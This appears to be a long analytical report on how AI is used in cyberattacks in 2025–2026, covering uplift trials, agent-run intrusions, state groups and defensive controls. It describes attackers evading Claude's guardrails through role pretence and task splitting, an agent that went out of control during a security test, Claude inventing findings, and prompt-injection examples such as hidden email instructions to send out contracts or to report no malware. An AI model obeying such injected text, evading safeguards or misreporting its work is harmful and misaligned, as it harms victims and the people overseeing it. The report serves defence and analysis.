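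The evidence on software flaws fits that picture less easily. Over two months, an AI system that Unit 42 built searched the code of 3,915 open-source projects. It confirmed 14,090 flaws, and nobody had reported 99.4% of these before. Unit 42 are defenders and passed on what they found, but an attacker with a similar system would have a supply of unknown flaws that used to take rare expertise to find, even if the break-in that followed looked ordinary.

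Attackers exploit known flaws quickly. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that when someone had published working example code for a flaw, 88% of the exploitation it observed between January and June came within 48 hours of publication. CrowdStrike says the trend began before frontier AI models and expects them to speed it up. Not every early attempt is necessarily an attack, however. After one Linux flaw became public in April, about 94% of the activity CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours was related to testing with the published code.

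### RAND's experiment

None of these observers can say what the same attackers would have managed without AI. Researchers study that question with uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one for AISI at the research organisation RAND and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

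Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to complete simulated attacks. Half of them, chosen at random, got AI models, and the rest worked without them. The attacks consisted of three chains of tasks, covering work on networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI group's models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

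On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the novices' gain came on the first few questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them enough basic knowledge or motivation to keep going. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

The effects on completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant, but AI may still have made a difference. If half the participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 of them. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size can reach 22 percentage points, so a real gain of 18 points might not be statistically significant. The trial could not detect a modest benefit on the harder chains because nearly everyone scored zero.

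Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either. They include only people who finished, so if AI helped some slower people finish who otherwise wouldn't have, the figures would understate how much time it saved.

Guardrails were more of an obstacle than in Talos' logs. Half the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The volunteers had less reason to persist than criminals do, and probably less practice.

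### Newer models on the same tasks

The trial's newest models dated from August 2025, and participants used them as chatbots, so they had to copy the advice, run the commands and work out what had gone wrong themselves. By the time RAND published the results in May 2026, that was an outdated way to use AI for programming.

RAND's researchers retried the same challenges with Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had eight hours. The researchers used plain instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

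This makes the trial's most reassuring result, published four weeks earlier, out of date. But Sperisen and colleagues infer the benefit to novices from how little the researchers had to do, since they didn't run a second trial that gave novices the agent and compared them with a control group. The models were newer and also acted as agents, so the test can't show which change mattered more. One model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

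The practice systems also had no defenders to watch the logs or disconnect machines, as a company might have. Sperisen and colleagues say future tests need active defenders because tests without them are becoming too easy.

AISI's measurements suggest why the trial became outdated so quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Length is measured by how long a human expert would take. At that rate, it would have more than tripled between August 2025 and April 2026, and the newest models were ahead of the trend. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Performance kept improving as the models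 got more computing time, with no sign of levelling off.

The American defence contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on their own against a simulated company network. According to its report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), four gained full control of the network and another four got as far as lateral movement. Only Claude Mythos completed the whole attack from outside without a stolen password. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and uses the results to argue for more investment in them, but it based its scores on the network's logs rather than the models' own reports.

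A competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggests that AI gives the most skilled teams a smaller advantage. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 that worked without them, on 36 challenges over 72 hours. Hack The Box puts the AI teams' advantage at 3.89 times on tasks of medium difficulty, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Teams chose whether to use AI, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the two groups.

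The smaller advantage at the top agrees with RAND's hint that novices gain more. It's also compatible with Talos' view that skilled attackers do the most impressive things with AI, since they start from a higher level and can still do more even if AI helps them less. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on uplift trials and recorded some remedies for the trials' problems, such as shared libraries of tasks. These would make it easier to repeat a trial on new models before the old results are out of date.

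### Familiar techniques, different operations

ReliaQuest, Red Canary and Sophos all say that AI speeds up attacks without changing the basic techniques, and most of the Black Hat research points to the same conclusion. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of sources suggests, because they cite many of the same cases and classify what they see using the same catalogue.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, take a different view. Their *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), published the day after ReliaQuest's report, argues that AI is "reshaping the structure of cyber operations" as well as accelerating them. AI can easily compress attackers' work, such as finding flaws and deceiving people, into fewer steps. It can't do this as readily for defenders, who have to check alerts, coordinate teams and repair systems without breaking them. The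 National Academies therefore expect attackers to gain more in the near term, and defenders perhaps later. Red Canary thinks defenders already benefit more.

The National Academies drew on existing research and expert advice, and the project's terms ruled out formal findings. The experts say there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI carries out attacks or defends against them, so their confidence about who benefits first is hard to check.

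Anthropic comes closest to explaining how both sides could be right. All 13,873 of its observations fitted somewhere in MITRE's catalogue, so by that test nothing was new. But an espionage campaign it disrupted in 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, the same number as many medium-risk accounts. The campaign stood out because Claude chained the steps together with little human direction, and the catalogue had no entry for that. Researchers who count techniques can therefore find the same ones every year even as AI replaces the person who used to carry them out.

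### Whether AI is used deep inside networks

ReliaQuest places most AI use in the early stages of an attack. Anthropic's figures show the same for the typical user, but its announcement emphasises a shift towards later stages, where other investigators have also seen AI used. One attacker in Talos' collection switched from a model that refused to one without guardrails, and ended up with an agent that copied a database of more than 1,300 users. Talos also found a set of AI agents called Hephaestus that worked unattended from scouting to lasting access and broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Sophos strongly suspects that extortionists using the DragonForce ransomware had AI write a report on a victim's stolen files, including the legal risks, to pressure the victim during the ransom negotiation.

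Part of the disagreement arises because AI use leaves more traces in some stages of an attack than in others. The text in a phishing page or web shell can include signs of AI use, such as an odd comment or a stray emoji. An intruder who asks a model which command to run next leaves only the command, which looks the same whether or not a model suggested it. ReliaQuest would therefore find more AI use in the early stages of an attack even if attackers used it equally throughout.

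Anthropic doesn't have that problem, because it can read the requests, and it still found only 54 of 832 accounts using Claude for lateral movement. So missing evidence doesn't fully explain why AI use appears concentrated in the early stages of attacks. The share may be too low if attackers take their most sensitive work to models that nobody monitors, as the one in Talos' collection did after a refusal. It may also be too high for attackers in general, since the accounts Anthropic could describe in detail were probably the more ambitious ones.

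The models' lack of ability no longer keeps the number small. Eight of the 18 models in Booz Allen's test, including the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, got at least as far as lateral movement. Anthropic's data end in March 2026, before any of those three came out. ReliaQuest's description of where attackers use AI is more likely to be out of date for capable intruders than for people who build phishing pages.

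## ReliaQuest's forecasts and what has happened since

In the closing chapter of its June report, ReliaQuest forecast that AI agents would work deeper inside networks, that more governments would use AI for hacking, and that companies' own AI systems would become targets. It had also made two forecasts in 2025.

### The 2025 forecasts

In 2025 ReliaQuest saw forum members asking for deepfake software made for particular platforms, such as Zoom. It had found no such tool, but thought one would probably appear within three months. ReliaQuest doesn't return to this forecast in the closing chapter of its 2026 study, and there is no good evidence that it came true. A tool made for Zoom would have had little advantage, because any meeting program will accept a face swap as webcam video.

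ReliaQuest also predicted, without setting a deadline, that state groups would begin to specialise in custom AI tools. By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting new AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that changed their behaviour while running. State groups have since built their own attack systems, though the best-documented ones rely on existing models such as Claude. The forecast was right if software built around another company's model counts as a custom tool.

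### The November 2025 espionage case

ReliaQuest based its forecast about agents partly on a case that Anthropic published in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, including looking for weak points, adapting exploits and moving between machines. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* also lists analysing the collected intelligence among Claude's tasks.

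The attackers got past Claude's guardrails by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. According to Anthropic, people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as when to start exploiting a flaw. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

Many security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces such as addresses and file hashes that other investigators can look for in their own records, so outsiders had no way to check its account. Critics also said that the attackers had used ordinary open-source hacking tools, and that Anthropic stood to gain from a story about how capable its model was. Some researchers doubted that Claude had worked so well for spies, because it often refused the researchers' own requests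 or made mistakes.

Anthropic had already conceded part of the last point when it reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The objection about ordinary tools is correct but doesn't contradict the main claim, which was that a model operated the tools. The lack of indicators is a more serious problem. Anthropic published indicators for a Russian group in 2026, and Microsoft separately described one of that group's methods. This makes Anthropic's investigations more credible in general but doesn't confirm the Chinese case.

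The 80–90% figure is also easy to misread as a measure of how much the model controlled the operation. Most of the work in an intrusion is routine, so a person who makes five decisions while a model runs thousands of commands does very little of the work but still controls the operation. ReliaQuest concluded from the case only that attackers were testing such methods, and this was justified even if Anthropic's estimate was too high.

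### Agents in attacks from July to December 2026

Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems and run the whole attack. Moyo (2026) reports in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* that the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The agent was OpenAI's, and the breach happened during security testing, so the case is strong evidence of what an agent can do to a real company but not of what criminals were doing.

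Security companies disagreed that summer about whether any attacker had gone as far. Check Point Research said in its *AI Security Report 2026* that AI had gone from assisting attackers to running operations, and cited a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that also investigates cyberattacks, described a ransomware intrusion called JADEPUFFER that an agent had carried out "end-to-end". But in September Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack, though it had seen agents coordinate parts of attacks under human direction, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

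They may have used different definitions. If a person picks the victim and an agent does everything else, some investigators would call the attack autonomous and others wouldn't. Attacks with some human direction could also be fast. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers whose agents took over a cloud resource, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials, all in under six hours.

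Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, covers cases between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that the approach in the Chinese case had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. One reason is that anyone can now download an agent framework, which is software that gives a model hacking tools and organises their use. In most of the operations Anthropic described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. But Anthropic selected its most notable cases for the report, and few of the banned accounts in its earlier study used Claude to spread through networks.

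In one of these cases, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, from over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says agents did nearly all the work. A script could have copied the tokens just as quickly, so the agents probably helped more with working out how an unfamiliar system was organised.

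Google changed its assessment on 16 November. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that compares popular software before and after a patch. The system infers the flaw from the difference, then writes an exploit and runs it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Google believes no human took part in any stage of the intrusion, though people had built the system and given it access to AI models.

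Attackers have compared patched and unpatched software by hand for decades. Automating the comparison leaves organisations less time to install a patch, but the resulting exploits don't always work. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of two patches for PHP, a programming language used on many websites, and that most didn't work.

Later that month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC said a framework called Artex was getting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state groups use it.

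The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two of the three against operators of critical infrastructure, though none caused major disruption. These cases can't be used to estimate how often agents succeed, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. Italy's national response team had observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours.

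Other cases are less certain. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files*, reported in September that an investigation was still under way. In December the AI company Perplexity blocked an agent looking for credentials to Amazon's cloud service, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Related attacks reportedly obtained cloud credentials from two other companies.

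The amount of human direction varied a good deal among the main cases:

| Case | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Chose about 30 targets and made the key decisions | A small number of break-ins |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Ran a security test in which the agent got out of hand | Access to some internal data and credentials |
| Software supplier, by August 2026 | A small part of the work | Data from about 200 customers |
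| French websites, reported November 2026 | Built and configured the system | Victims' data on the attackers' server |
| Swiss organisations, reported November 2026 | Not disclosed | Four break-ins in five confirmed attacks |

ReliaQuest's forecast that agents would move past first access came true within about five months. ReliaQuest had expected the change "over time", especially among well-funded state groups, but criminals were using agents this way at about the same time.

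### State groups beyond North Korea

In June, ReliaQuest called North Korea the most visible user of AI among the groups in its report and expected other states to catch up. Groups linked to Iran and China were already using AI in late 2025, according to iAfrica's summary of Google's findings. The Iranian group APT42 used Google's Gemini to research targets and invent convincing personas. Two groups linked to China, APT31 and UNC795, used AI to analyse software flaws, check code and build tools.

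ReliaQuest also expected states to invest more deeply in AI, and there is good evidence of this from Russia. Anthropic's September report describes a group it calls GTG-20006, whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

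The group's agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect its malware. If so, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it, then prepared the new version for use. Human operators intervened mainly to improve the agents' instructions. This goes further than the STAC6994 case, where the agents' known work was in a test laboratory. Anthropic says that a capable group could now, "at least in theory", rebuild its malware faster than defenders can write new signatures.

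The group got in by more familiar methods, mainly device-code phishing. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest wifi and redirected guests to pages that tried to infect their devices. Microsoft had described the hotel method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, so Anthropic isn't the only source for that part of its account.

The evidence on China is more mixed. Anthropic attributed the 2025 case to a Chinese group, but CyberInsider reports that by September 2026 another China-linked group observed by Google had only tried to build an agent that would study a target and decide what to do next. In November Google again described a China-linked group building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

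### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and unknown flaws

ReliaQuest thought Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, could shorten the time between finding a software flaw and using it in an attack. It noted that the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the models, and suggested that such restrictions might push other countries to develop their own alternatives.

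That account went out of date eight days after publication. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw the models, and access returned on 1 July. The 19-day interruption was probably too short to change another country's plans much, but governments may have taken it as a warning about relying on American models.

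Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos-class models in the hacking operations it disrupted up to August 2026. The attackers used its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse case involving the stronger models was illicit distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. These findings suggest that the attackers did not need the strongest models for these operations.

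Attackers seem to be using more unknown flaws. Google counted 22 that attackers exploited in August 2026. The average was eight a month in 2025, and the rate earlier in 2026 was 11 a month. If such flaws turned up independently at an average rate of 11 a month, only about 0.2% of months would have 22 or more, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But flaws often come in groups, because one attacker may use several. Google's count also doesn't show how many of them AI found.

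Defenders are finding far more flaws than this. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the widely used Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two findings are compatible because those attacks mostly used old weaknesses, such as passwords left in published code and services that required no password.

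### Workplace AI as a target

ReliaQuest also forecast that attackers would target the AI assistants and agents that companies connect to their email, calendars and code. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for the model in material it will read.

An AI assistant typically receives its user's request together with the text of any relevant emails or documents. A language model can't reliably separate instructions from information, so it may follow a sentence in an email as if the user had typed it. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the day's messages, and one message contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to find confidential contracts and send them to an outside address. The employee sees nothing unusual, but the assistant may follow the instructions if it can read the contracts and send email.

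Such an attack works only if the assistant reads text from strangers, has access to something valuable, and can send it out or act on it. An assistant that can only summarise a document is therefore a much less useful target than one that can also send messages or change files. ReliaQuest cites reports that major AI products had already leaked sensitive information this way.

Attackers have tried the same trick on security software. In 2025 ReliaQuest described Skynet, malware discovered that June. It contained a message telling any AI scanner to report that it had found no malware, but the message didn't work on up-to-date models.

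Attackers can also target the software around a model. In its May 2026 report, Google warned about compromised connectors, add-ons and gateways, which pass requests between a company's programs and its AI models (Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*). An intruder who controls one may be able to steal keys or use the company's own AI to search for data. In Anthropic's ShinyHunters cases, attackers stole AI keys from victims and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This was ordinary credential theft, and that key's owner may have paid for the attackers' AI use.

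The largest case came in late October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reports that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The attackers used Binance's own AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that this was the only new element and that the attackers could have done everything else without AI. Attackers can hijack a tool without prompt injection by taking over an employee's account and giving the tool instructions. Whether or not these attackers used prompt injection, they misused access that Binance had given the tool.

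ReliaQuest had expected attacks on workplace AI over the following year, and this one came four months later. It supports the forecast, but one very large theft doesn't show how common such attacks are. The sham interviews resemble the older fraud in which North Korean hackers pose as recruiters, so even this attack used a familiar method against a new target.

### Whether the tradecraft is still familiar

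On 22 June 2026, the day before ReliaQuest published, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that AI would fundamentally transform attack and defence within months. ReliaQuest said AI had not "yet" fundamentally changed how intrusions work. Both could be right, since the alliance was making a forecast and ReliaQuest was describing attacks it had already seen.

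By December, ReliaQuest's claim still held for the weaknesses attackers exploit. The NCSC said in November that it had seen no new weaknesses exploited, and that the agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. It also said that best practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks. The steps also came in a familiar order, even in Google's fully automated case: finding a flaw, exploiting it and installing a web shell.

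The claim holds less well for how attackers organise their work. A hypothetical attacker who spends 20 hours on each intrusion can attempt two in a 40-hour week. If agents reduce the attacker's part to one hour of choosing a target and reviewing the stolen data, the attacker can attempt 40. The techniques are the same, but far more organisations face an attempt, including small ones that were not worth 20 hours of work. The Swiss victims included small and medium-sized companies.

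Check Point treats this as a fundamental change, while the NCSC emphasises how much is the same, but they mostly disagree about what to call the change. A more practical disagreement is about detection. The NCSC says the agents are noisy and easy to detect for now, but Italy's response team says each of their actions looks like normal traffic. The two claims are compatible if defenders look at the number and order of the actions instead of judging each one separately.

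Models can already do more in tests than investigators have seen attackers do with them. Claude Mythos completed a whole attack in Booz Allen's test, and in December the NCSC published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The attacks investigators have described mostly used less capable models and known weaknesses. Guardrails probably explain part of this gap. Attackers also have little reason to pay to find an unknown flaw while they can still get into so many organisations with a password left in public code.

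## How organisations can defend themselves

ReliaQuest tells defenders that they need sound basic controls and a faster response, with automation wherever practical, rather than a separate strategy for AI.

Existing defences should still work if AI changes the pace of attacks more than the methods. A rule that blocks one kind of sign-in works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email that led to the attempt. ReliaQuest's *Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) lists the weaknesses behind most customer incidents in 2025: poor logging, computers without security software, remote access without multi-factor authentication, flaws in internet-facing devices, help desks that are easy to fool, and weak passwords. All except weak passwords were also on the previous year's list.

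The advice would no longer be enough if attackers stopped needing those weaknesses. Patching doesn't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and it helps less if attackers strike before the patch is in place. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) found that attackers start scanning for a new flaw within 15 minutes of its announcement. If intruders also routinely reached a second machine within a few minutes, few security teams could respond in time, and organisations would have to rely mostly on prevention.

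The advice does not fully cover AI assistants that follow instructions hidden in emails. This is a new kind of weakness, so companies need specific rules about what their AI tools may read, send and change.

### Which control stops which attack

Most of these controls work well against one kind of attack and do nothing about another.

| Control | Works against | Doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Passkeys | Imitation sign-in pages | Device-code phishing, malicious apps that a user approves |
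| Blocking device-code sign-in | Device-code phishing | Imitation sign-in pages |
| Administrator approval of apps | Malicious apps that ask for access to files | Device-code phishing through Microsoft's own apps |
| Calling back on a known number | Fake help-desk calls, false payment requests | Requests that nobody thinks to check |
| Monitoring new files on servers | Web shells, whoever wrote them | Malware that runs only in memory, stolen accounts |
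| Behavioural detection | Disguised malware such as DeepLoad | Intruders who act like the account's owner |
| Approved sources for AI tools | Fake installers and extensions | Staff who want a tool that isn't on the list |
| Live identity checks in hiring | Applicants who can't do the work they claim | Skilled applicants, hired stand-ins |

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The website holds one, and the user's phone or computer holds the other, stored with the site's address. When the user signs in, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it only if the browser is at that address. An imitation page has a different address, so the device has no matching key for it, however convincing it looks. Passkeys don't protect against device-code phishing, because it uses a genuine page.

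ReliaQuest advises companies to stop employees from connecting outside apps on their own, and to have an administrator check each app against an approved list. If a ShinyHunters caller then persuades an employee to approve a malicious app, the approval has no effect. Device-code phishing bypasses this control because, as Push Security explains, the attackers request access in the name of Microsoft apps that the company already trusts.

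Calling back is the simplest control in the table. When someone claiming to be from the IT department phones, the employee hangs up and calls the department on a number from the company directory. The attacker may have a cloned voice but can't control where the second call goes. Feminella and Keyes also recommend that the help desk call an employee's registered number before resetting a password. Calling back fails if the number came from the attacker's email, or if the attacker has already changed the number on file.

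### Closing the device-code route

Microsoft's business customers can block device-code sign-in with Conditional Access, a feature that applies the customer's own rules to every sign-in. Blocking it usually causes little disruption. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) records Microsoft's guidance that customers rarely use device-code sign-in, while attackers use it frequently.

The FBI and Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, IMDA, both recommend restricting device codes. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) advises companies to find out who uses device codes, then block the codes except where the business needs them. Companies that can't block them completely should exempt their emergency accounts, so that a mistake in the rule doesn't lock out administrators. IMDA recommends limiting device codes to approved applications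 and refusing sign-ins from devices the company doesn't manage.

Microsoft suggests starting in report-only mode, which records what a rule would have blocked without blocking it. If a company finds that only its meeting-room equipment uses device codes, Microsoft suggests allowing them for those devices at one network location.

Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* reports that around 25% of companies that had paid for Conditional Access hadn't set it up, and Push Security often finds rules still in report-only mode. Blocking device-code sign-in can disrupt the registration of new devices and some programmers' tools, and every exception leaves a gap. GitHub and Salesforce support device-code sign-in too, but Push Security says they offer no equivalent block.

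Companies can also accept sign-ins only from computers they manage. This works because the attacker's machine can't prove that it belongs to the company. Proofpoint recommends it as a second layer, since companies usually have to exempt some devices.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has guidance for the people who design these systems. *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*, by Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, notes that users are poorly equipped to judge which device they are approving. It recommends checking, where possible, that the two devices are close together, for example by short-range radio. An attacker in another country would fail this check. But the sign-in service can't measure the distance itself, so the check depends on the devices' hardware, and many older televisions and printers will probably never support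 it.

If an attacker gets in, the company has to cancel the account's tokens. Microsoft found that existing access tokens often keep working for up to an hour afterwards, and that the attackers it studied used that hour. It therefore recommends temporarily disabling the account, even though this interrupts the employee's work.

### Servers, scripts and AI tools

The public folders on a web server rarely change between updates, so a new program there is suspicious whatever its code looks like. ReliaQuest recommends restricting uploads to these folders, raising an alert when a file appears or changes, and automatically cutting the server off from the network if the file is a web shell. On one SAP server, the first command ran 60 seconds after the upload, faster than any containment time ReliaQuest reports. But that command only gathered information, so isolating the server a few minutes later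 could still have kept the attacker from spreading.

ReliaQuest recommends defending against DeepLoad by recording scripts as Windows runs them and checking Windows Management Instrumentation for instructions the attacker left behind. Signs that an online account has been compromised are an unusual app approval, a token used from a data centre, or several new devices in quick succession. None of these is conclusive. Push Security says a fraudulent device-code sign-in looks identical to a genuine one in the identity provider's records, and a remote worker may also appear to be in two places. Defenders often have to wait for the attacker's next step before they can be confident.

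ReliaQuest recommends giving developers a list of approved AI tools, with checked download links and instructions. This gives them less reason to use a search engine, where they may click on an advertisement for a fake tool. ReliaQuest also recommends blocking unsigned scripts, which would protect some developers who ignore the list. It gives no figures on how well either measure works. The list's success probably depends on how quickly the organisation adds new tools to it.

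### Checking remote job applicants

For remote job interviews, ReliaQuest recommends unscripted technical questions, live coding on camera and follow-up questions about past work. It argues that AI struggles when a candidate has to show real knowledge on the spot. It also recommends in-person identity checks for riskier roles.

This is one of the study's weaker arguments. Many North Korean workers can program, and a chatbot can suggest answers during a call. Meeting the candidate in person is better, but to catch a hired stand-in, the employer has to keep checking that the person interviewed is the one doing the job.

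Controls on the company's laptop may be more dependable. ReliaQuest suggests allowing only approved USB devices, blocking remote-control programs and raising an alert when someone connects remote-control hardware. These controls check for signs that someone is operating the laptop remotely, so even a perfect face swap doesn't defeat them.

### What phishing training achieves

ReliaQuest also advises companies to retrain staff on everything AI can fake, including voices, video and polished text. The best evidence on phishing training suggests that this would help only a little.

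In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten simulated phishing campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Employees in the training groups who clicked on a phishing link saw a training page, while those in the control group saw only an error message.

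Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. The choice of email mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others around 30%.

The result was poor partly because only people who click see the training, and in a typical exercise about 10% of staff clicked. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

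In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a university between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next about 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. The researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page made people 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click again. Pages that explained how to report an email could largely remove this effect. Everyone who clicked saw some kind of page, so the study can't show what would have happened without one.

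The results suggest giving stronger technical protection, rather than more lessons, to the people who click most often. They also suggest that reporting suspicious emails may be a better training goal than never clicking. Staff at the university reported 5.6% of the simulated emails. At that rate, an email sent to 1,000 people would produce 56 reports, and the security team needs only one early report to start deleting the other copies.

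Neither study tested device codes or ClickFix. Proofpoint notes that the usual advice to check a page's address doesn't help against device-code phishing, because the address is genuine. A narrower rule, such as never entering a code that someone else sent, might work better. ReliaQuest thinks focused training can still help against ClickFix. That seems reasonable for most staff, but less so for developers.

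### Four minutes against 16 hours

ReliaQuest's main evidence for automation is a comparison of containment times. In February 2026, it announced that organisations using AI and automation can contain threats within 4 minutes, compared with "up to 16 hours" manually. Later in the announcement, an executive gives 16 hours as the average, and the wording on Business Wire is "up to 16 hours on average". If 16 hours is the maximum, the typical manual response could be far quicker.

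The manual figure has also grown about two and a half times in a year. ReliaQuest (2025) compared "as little as 3 minutes" with 6.3 hours. The increase is more likely to have come from better-staffed customers adopting automation, which left the slower ones in the manual group, than from analysts becoming that much slower.

Other ReliaQuest figures imply a much smaller gap. ReliaQuest says one customer, Donnelly Financial Solutions, went from 2 hours to 3 minutes. A ReliaQuest slide presentation (2026) reports that the average time to contain a threat fell by about 80%. A cut of that size would reduce 16 hours to just over three hours, or 20 minutes to 4.

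The two groups of incidents may not be alike either. Feminella and Keyes advise companies to let software act on high-confidence alerts. People then get the ambiguous cases, which take longer because someone has to investigate them. A fair test would randomly assign similar alerts to software or analysts and measure errors as well as response time. ReliaQuest's announcements don't describe such a test.

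They don't say when the clock starts, either. Rapid7's *What Is Mean-Time-to-Contain (MTTC)?* defines the measure as running from detection, whereas breakout time runs from the attacker's first access. To stop an intruder from reaching a second machine, a company needs:

detection time + containment time < breakout time

ReliaQuest reports an average breakout time of 34 minutes, so a company that takes 4 minutes to contain an intruder has 30 minutes to notice the intrusion. In the fastest case, breakout took 4 minutes, and the company would have had to notice immediately.

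Automation is still almost certainly faster, because software can disable an account in seconds, even at night when the analyst may be asleep. How much faster it is on comparable incidents is unknown.

### What false alarms cost

Software that acts within minutes will sometimes lock out the wrong person. ReliaQuest's slides include a step for re-enabling an account after a false alarm, so the company evidently expects some false alarms, but it doesn't say how often they happen.

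Whether to act automatically depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the loss avoided by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Automatic action is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

p > C / (L + C)

Suppose that wrongly locking an employee's account costs $100 in lost work, and that immediately locking a compromised one saves $5,000. Automatic locking pays if at least 2% of the alerts are real. For a server that takes customers' orders, a false alarm might cost $50,000 and a correct response might save $100,000, so at least a third of the alerts would have to be real. A company could therefore sensibly let software lock ordinary accounts on fairly weak evidence but have a person decide about the server.

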